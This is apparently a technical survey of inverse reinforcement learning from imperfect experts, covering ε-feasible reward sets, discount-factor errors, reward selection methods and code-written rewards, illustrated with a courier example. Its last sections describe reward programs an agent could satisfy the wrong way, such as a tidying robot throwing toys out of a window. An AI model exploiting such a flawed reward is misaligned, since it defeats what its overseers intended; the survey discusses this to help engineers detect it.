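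Their experiments support the positive result. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the randomness of the environment or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated players misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. The last experiment used a policy learned from ten real players, who often failed to allow for gravity. In all of them, the reward error was small when the divergence was small.

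These conditions are much more favourable than is usual for this problem. Each experiment has only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that the right behaviour model would identify the reward uniquely, which removes the ambiguity between rewards of different shapes and sizes. In the experiment with real players, the assumed model improves by gradually mixing in the learned human policy, so every step leads directly towards the right answer. The results are good evidence that small errors in a behaviour model need not be disastrous when few things are unknown. They don't contradict Skalse and Abate, whose conditions describe what can go wrong in general.

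Under the ε assumption, this sensitivity leads to uncertainty instead of a wrong answer. In the example of the expert who takes B about half the time, a reward that favours B by 0.001 and one that favours A by 0.001 both give the expert a gap of about 0.0005. Both rewards pass at ε = 0.001, so the observer cannot tell which action the true reward favours.

### An expert who doesn't look far enough ahead

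A wrong planning horizon is a common source of errors too large for a small ε to cover. Suppose a student can choose either leisure, which is worth 0.35 at every step, or five steps of training worth nothing, followed by a job worth 1 at every later step. The normalised return of training is γ⁵, which is 0.59 if γ = 0.9 but 0.33 if γ = 0.8, so a student with γ = 0.8 chooses leisure. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 calculates that leisure falls 0.24 short of the optimal return under the true reward. With ε = 0.1, the observer rejects that reward and concludes that the job is worth at most 0.76 per step.

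In general, if an expert is optimal for a discount factor γ′ and the observer uses a larger γ, the expert's normalised gap can be as large as

(γ − γ′) / (1 − γ′).

This limit follows from one term of a theorem in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025). For discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, the limit is 0.5, and an observer who sets ε that high will learn very little. Correcting the discount factor is much better than raising ε, because the student's gap is zero at γ = 0.8.

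If the observer doesn't know the expert's discount factor γ, they can follow Xu and colleagues, who call a reward feasible if the expert is optimal under it for at least one discount factor. This keeps the true reward in the feasible set but also adds many others. Even if the job is worth the maximum of 1, leisure is the student's best choice for any γ up to 0.81, so seeing the student choose leisure no longer rules out any value for the job.

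Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence between the model and the expert when the assumed discount factor is wrong. With K actions, rewards of size at most R, an assumed factor γ and a true factor γ′, the divergence is at most 2KR|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). For two actions, R = 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this is 20. A model that gives each action a probability of one half when the expert always chooses the same one has a divergence of only 0.69. The bound is therefore useful only when the error in the discount factor is very small.

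Xu and colleagues' main finding is about a different mismatch, where the expert plans far ahead and the observer deliberately uses a shorter horizon. A larger discount factor makes more policies optimal for some reward, so it is easier to overfit a small log, while a smaller one makes the learned policy neglect the future. Their bound on the policy's loss has one term for each effect, and with little data the best discount factor can be well below the expert's. In experiments on four tasks, they chose the horizon by cross-validation, and the results agreed with the theory. A horizon chosen this way helps a policy imitate the expert, but it isn't an estimate of how far ahead the expert looks.

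### Setting ε in practice

The best evidence about ε comes from tasks where the reward is known. Schwarzer and colleagues describe several projects that use such tasks to estimate how people behave. One of them, by Milliken and Hollinger, judges people's driving skill from the fact that hitting obstacles is bad. An observer could do the same for ε by giving the expert m tasks with known rewards, calculating the relative gap in each, and using the largest gap as the threshold for the new task. If the new task is as likely as any of the others to have the largest gap, the chance that this threshold is too low is at most 1/(m + 1), or 5% with 19 tasks. That assumption may fail if the new task is unlike the others. For example, a courier who has been tested only in dry towns may do much worse in a stormy one.

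Comparing the expert with a stronger rival gives only a lower limit on ε, because the rival may not be optimal either. To get an upper limit, the observer has to add the rival's own gap from optimal, which requires an assumption about the rival. The observer also has to measure the difference between the expert and the rival under the true reward, which is what the observer is trying to infer.

Kim and colleagues suggest tuning an unknown ε by starting with a mild value and lowering it gradually, while watching performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. They present this as a heuristic and leave better methods to future work. Whether it works depends on what the validation data measure. If the data are more demonstrations from the same expert, tuning will favor rewards that predict the expert's mistakes. A reward that makes A better in storms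 predicts the courier perfectly, so tuning would push ε below 0.002 and exclude the true reward. Data on how well policies do at the real task can correct this, but an observer with such data already has some independent measure of the true reward.

If none of these methods gives a reliable number, the observer can report how the conclusions depend on ε. For a single candidate, this takes no extra work because its gap is the smallest ε at which it passes. Readers can then compare the reported gap with their own limit. For a broader conclusion, the observer can report the ε at which it stops following from the log. The table does this for the courier, assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and a known occupancy measure.

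| Conclusion | Follows from the log if ε is at most |
|---|---|
| B is better by at most 0.1 on ordinary days | 0.099 |
| B is better by at most 0.5 in storms | 0.005 |
| B is better by at most 0.1 in storms | 0.001 |

The first conclusion would hold even if the courier were nearly fifty times worse than it is. The last is false, because B is better by 0.2 in storms, and it follows only if ε is set below the courier's true gap. An observer who doesn't know that gap can still see that the claims about storms depend on the courier being almost perfect. With a finite log, the observer should subtract the accuracy α from each limit in the table. With 1,000 runs and an error of 0.043, only the first conclusion would remain.

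## What can the rewards that pass the test be used for?

In the environment where the expert acted, an inferred reward can improve on copying the expert by at most ε, because by assumption no policy beats the expert by more than ε under the true reward r\*. Even knowing r\* exactly would add only 0.002 to the average return of the courier who always takes route A. An inferred reward can be more useful when the environment changes, or when someone wants to check what another agent is pursuing or explain the expert's behaviour.

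Copying the expert remains safe when a change only removes or worsens options the expert doesn't use. For example, if the city closes route B or puts a toll on it, the courier's return stays the same and the best achievable return cannot rise, so always taking A is still ε-optimal.

Other changes increase the total loss from the same mistakes. Suppose only the starting distribution changes, and the copied policy visits each state-action pair at most fifty times as often as before. The loss from each action, V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), stays the same, so the error-budget formula limits the new gap to 50ε. In a town where half the days are stormy, always taking A loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, fifty times the original 0.002. Knowing the reward in storms would now help, but at ε = 0.01 the courier's log contains no information about it.

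### Why a passing reward can be unsafe to optimise

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues explain why it is unsafe to train an agent on an arbitrary reward that passes the test, even if the observer knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly. They look for a condition on a reward r that would guarantee that policies that do well under r also do well under r\*.

Training on r can produce a policy that does badly under r\*, even if the expert is optimal under r. Other policies may also be optimal under r, and the demonstrations don't limit how bad those are under r\*. Having the expert's policy be the only optimal one doesn't help much, because reinforcement learning usually finds a policy that is only nearly optimal. For example, suppose r gives 0.5 for route A and 0.499 for route B in all weather. Always taking A is the only optimal policy, but an agent that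 always takes B falls only 0.001 short of it. Under r\*, that agent's gap is 0.495. A reward can pass the consistency test and still have both problems.

Lazzati and colleagues conclude that every policy that is nearly optimal under r must have an occupancy measure close to the expert's. For a deterministic expert, a simple "copying reward" meets this condition. It pays 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits, and 0 for everything else. If an agent first departs from the expert's choices at step t, it loses at least (1 − γ)γᵗ of normalised return under the copying reward. Under r\*, the departure can affect all rewards from step t onwards, which have a total weight of γᵗ. An agent that falls η short of the maximum under the copying reward therefore has a true gap of at most

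ε + η / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, that is ε + 0.01. But an agent trained this way only imitates the expert, so we learn nothing new from the reward about what the expert wants.

The appendix also proves that no algorithm can recover a single reward under which every policy's return is guaranteed to be close to its return under r\*. For example, suppose A is worth 1 in all weather and B is worth either 0 or 1. The courier is optimal in both cases, but always taking B returns 0 in one and 1 in the other, so any single estimate of that return is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. According to Lazzati and colleagues, earlier papers on the feasible set, which seem to guarantee this accuracy, show only that an algorithm can approximate each possible true reward if someone supplies the value and advantage functions that identify it.

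Despite this impossibility result, the copying reward is safe in the original environment, although it may give very inaccurate returns for other policies. Those returns start to matter when the agent moves to an environment where it can't repeat what the expert did.

### Selecting one reward from the set

As in their grid experiment, Kim and colleagues select the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a poor baseline policy. If d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and d_base is the baseline's, they maximise

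Σ r(s, a) [d̄(s, a) − d_base(s, a)]

over the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's ε limit.

Suppose the courier's baseline is to choose a route by coin toss. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the method gives 1 to A and 0 to B in all weather, which is the copying reward. If rewards must sum to 1, the method assigns all of it to taking A on ordinary days, when the courier and the baseline differ most. An agent trained on that reward has no preference between the routes in storms. The ε limit doesn't affect either result, because the courier is exactly optimal under both rewards.

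The choice of baseline also matters, because the objective doesn't depend on the reward of a route that neither the courier nor the baseline takes. Such a route, C, could receive the same reward as A, and an agent might then take it however bad it really is. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random baseline when there is no natural one, which would avoid the problem here. Their theorems about the remaining rewards don't limit how badly an agent trained on the selected reward can do under r\*.

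Another option is to average the plausible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for a policy that minimizes the gap between the best achievable return and its own return, averaged over the set of rewards, in an environment that may differ from the expert's. For each reward, the best achievable return doesn't depend on the policy chosen, and the policy's return is linear in the reward. So the policy with the smallest average gap is optimal under the average reward, or centroid.

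The same argument works for the ε-feasible set with any weights. In the original environment, the expert's gap is at most ε under every reward in the set, so the policy with the smallest average gap also has an average gap of at most ε. That policy's gap under r\* can be larger.

Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead give equal weight to all rewards whose value and advantage functions stay within certain limits, which makes all deterministic policies equally likely. If the expert is deterministic and optimal, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in each state the expert visits, like the copying reward. The paper's algorithm gives every action in an unvisited state the same reward, 1/K if there are K actions.

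An agent that maximises this centroid in the original environment reproduces the expert's behaviour, so its gap is at most ε even if the expert is not exactly optimal. Estimating the centroid takes little data, because the observer only has to see every state the expert visits. The paper's bound implies that 369 trips are enough for the courier, with 95% confidence.

In a new environment, the centroid can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose an expert starts in the leftmost of five cells, presses "right" four times and then stays in cell 5. In the new environment, someone has swapped the left and right buttons. Pressing "right" in cell 1 now pushes the agent against the wall, and the centroid gives a reward of 1 for doing this forever. If r\* gives a reward of 1 only in cell 5, the agent earns nothing, while the best policy earns 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656.

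Lazzati and Metelli also simulate reversed controls, on a 10 × 10 grid. Their method tends to replay the expert's actions wherever it can. For an expert that maximises reward plus entropy, the centroid is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work had found this reward could cause errors in new environments.

Knowing what the reward depends on solves the problem in the corridor. If the reward depends only on the cell, swapping the buttons doesn't change any path's return. After the swap, an agent that presses "left" four times follows the expert's path, so it is ε-optimal.

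A reward may fit the expert perfectly but be hard for an agent to learn from with few samples. In *Balancing Sample Efficiency and Suboptimality in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Damiani, Manganini and colleagues (2022) therefore choose the reward and a discount factor together, aiming to keep the policy the agent will learn close to the expert's.

Shaping shows how much this choice can matter. If only cell 5 pays, an untrained agent gets no reward until it happens to arrive there. Shaping that reward with the potential Φ = V\* gives an average reward of

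r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

This is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so the agent can learn to act optimally from immediate rewards alone. But someone first has to know V\*, or at least approximate it.

### Choosing a policy that never does worse than the expert

An observer can also choose a policy without settling on a reward. One cautious rule is to maximise the worst-case advantage over the expert:

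max over d of min over r in R_ε of Σ r(s, a) [d(s, a) − d_E(s, a)].

Syed and Schapire used an objective of this form in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

In the original environment, the resulting policy is ε-optimal under r\* if the ε assumption holds. The observer could always choose the expert's own policy, whose advantage is zero under every reward, so the best worst-case advantage is at least zero. The chosen policy therefore does at least as well as the expert under every reward in R_ε. Under the ε assumption, r\* is in R_ε and the expert's gap under r\* is at most ε, so the chosen policy's gap is also at most ε.

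The worst-case methods that Lazzati and Metelli discuss instead minimise the largest gap from the best policy over the set of rewards. In the original environment, the resulting gap is also at most ε, because the expert's largest gap is at most ε. However, this minimisation is generally hard because finding the largest gap means maximising a convex function of the reward. By contrast, the advantage over the expert is linear in both the reward and the occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the policy whose smallest advantage over the set is largest.

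But this rule may be too cautious to be useful. If ε is positive and R_ε allows every reward between 0 and 1, the rule always returns the expert's own behaviour. To see why, take any other occupancy measure d and consider the reward

r(s, a) = 1/2 + τ [d_E(s, a) − d(s, a)].

For small enough τ, this reward is so close to constant that the expert's gap is below ε, so the reward is in the set. Under it, d earns less than the expert by τ times the sum of the squared differences between their two measures. Every departure from the expert therefore earns less than the expert under at least one reward in the set. The same argument works in a new environment if the comparison is with the expert's copied policy. This result, too, follows from the fact that any reward can be shrunk until it is in the set.

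Outside knowledge can make the rule useful. Suppose the observer knows that A is better by 0.5 on ordinary days and that B is better by at least 0.1 in storms. Taking B in storms then improves the return by at least 0.001, so the rule recommends it. The true improvement is 0.002. The choice of method doesn't matter here because B is the better route in storms under every remaining reward.

The methods disagree when the observer can't tell from what they know which route is better. In the last column of the table, the observer knows only that B's advantage in storms, y, lies between −0.1 and 1. All values in that range get equal weight, and the baseline is coin-tossing.

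| What the method optimises | Guarantee in the original environment | Route in storms |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over a baseline (Kim and colleagues) | No limit on the true gap of an agent trained on the reward | A |
| Average gap (Lazzati and Metelli) | Average gap over the set is at most ε | B |
| Closeness of the learned policy to the expert's (Damiani and colleagues) | True gap is at most ε if the agent learns the expert's policy | A |
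| Worst-case advantage over the expert | True gap is at most ε | A |

The average-gap method chooses B because the average of y is 0.45. B is the right choice for the true value of 0.2, but it would have been wrong if y had been −0.1. An observer who can accept a small loss for a probable gain might prefer this method, but someone who has promised never to do worse than the courier should not.

The set can also help check another agent. If the agent's reward is known, the observer can test that reward for consistency. If only its policy is known, two linear programs give the smallest and largest advantage it could have over the expert. At ε = 0.01, an agent that takes B only in storms could be from 0.01 worse than the courier to 0.01 better. An agent that always takes B could be from 1 worse to 0.01 better. An inspector could let the first agent operate without knowing which route is better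 in storms.

Explanations of the courier's behaviour should likewise claim only what holds under every reward in the set.

### What more environments can and cannot fix

Watching the expert in several environments can provide some of the missing information. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer chooses an environment from a fixed collection for each demonstration. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of known strength. The observer first cycles through all the environments to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the environment that would add the most information about poorly known parts of the reward.

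The paper trains an optimal policy on the inferred reward in each environment and measures success by the largest loss among these policies under the true reward. After the initial cycles, a bound on this loss falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments there are. For an environment outside the collection, the bound has an additional term for parts of the reward that matter there but that no environment in the collection reveals. More demonstrations from the collection don't reduce this term.

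An imperfect expert adds another error of this kind. The paper reports that its transfer guarantees still hold when the expert departs from the assumed model, for example because the entropy bonus has a different strength, but the bounds gain an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This suboptimality includes the entropy bonus, so it isn't quite the same as ε, but like ε, it doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. More trips by the courier, for example, would never show that taking A in storms is a mistake.

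In the paper's experiments, choosing environments carefully greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. With a collection of 100 mazes, active selection without the initial cycles needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. In another experiment, the researchers trained each method on 100 demonstrations from randomly generated environments and tested it on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss for two kinds of training collection, one whose environments all differ from each other to a similar degree and one where the degree of difference varies.

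| Method | Similar differences | Varying differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without initial cycles | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Cycling through all environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than a copied policy in both cases. Inferring a reward was clearly better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. The experts in these experiments followed the assumed model exactly, so the results don't show how much an expert's mistakes would reduce the advantage.

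Some of the choices also depend on that model. Active selection often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. In those mazes, an expert with an entropy bonus moves at random, which reveals that all the reachable cells have the same reward. An ε-optimal expert might stand still, which would show only that going elsewhere isn't much better.

### Answers with many correct versions

Language models often learn from example answers, usually by maximising likelihood, which means making those answers as probable as possible. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions that have many correct answers, where giving any one of them is enough. It assumes that the reward, meaning the rule that separates correct from incorrect answers, belongs to a known finite class. The demonstrator can choose among correct answers in any way, however complicated, whereas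 theory that supports maximising likelihood assumes that the demonstrator's way of answering belongs to a simple class. The paper shows that maximising likelihood can fail under its assumption, and gives a method that needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules in the class.

A voting scheme shows how a logarithm can arise. Each rule starts with one vote, and the learner gives the answer whose accepting rules have the most votes in total. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, the learner removes every rule that rejects it, then doubles the votes of the remaining rules that reject the learner's own answer.

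The total number of votes never increases. Votes double only for the rules that accept the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's, and these had no more votes than the rules just removed for accepting only the learner's answer. The true rule is never removed, and its votes double whenever the learner makes a mistake. With a million rules, the learner can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong.

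A rule that accepts every answer also survives, just as a constant reward passes the consistency test. It does no harm here because it adds equally to every answer's vote. The learner uses all the surviving rules together instead of choosing one.

The guarantee requires every demonstration to be correct, since one wrong answer would remove the true rule. If the demonstrator may be wrong on a fraction ε of questions, the observer can keep every rule under which at most that fraction of the demonstrated answers are wrong, allowing for sampling error. This is the consistency test when every question has a correct answer under each rule. But the limit of 19 mistakes is no longer guaranteed.

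### Rewards written as code

A reward is easier to use as an explanation if people can read it. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as programs, based on expert demonstrations. An evolutionary search then repeatedly revises the programs to find ones that fit the demonstrations better. The paper tests this on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, and AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. A readable reward can still be wrong, but an engineer could read the program and notice, for instance, that it rewards opening an app without checking whether a message was sent.

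*Code as Reward* (2024) had already used a simple check for programs of this kind, written by a vision-language model. Each program had to classify expert trajectories as successes and random ones as failures.

If a program scores each run as 1 for success and 0 for failure, meeting the requirement on expert trajectories is enough to pass the consistency test. No policy can average more than 1, so the gap is at most ε if the expert succeeds in at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs, and zero if the expert always succeeds. There is therefore no need to search for a witness policy.

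Requiring random trajectories to fail excludes programs that always report success, which would otherwise pass with any expert. It also ensures that the expert's return is higher than a poor policy's. If the expert succeeds in 99% of runs and random behaviour in 5%, the program's best and worst returns differ by at least 0.94. The expert's relative gap is then at most 0.01/0.95, or about 0.011, so the program cannot have passed merely because its rewards are nearly constant.

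A program can meet both requirements and still let an agent succeed in the wrong way. Suppose a program for tidying a room checks only that there are no toys on the floor. An expert who puts the toys in a box succeeds, and a robot that moves at random almost always fails. But a robot that throws the toys out of the window also succeeds. To discover this, the engineer would have to train an agent on the program and watch what it does.
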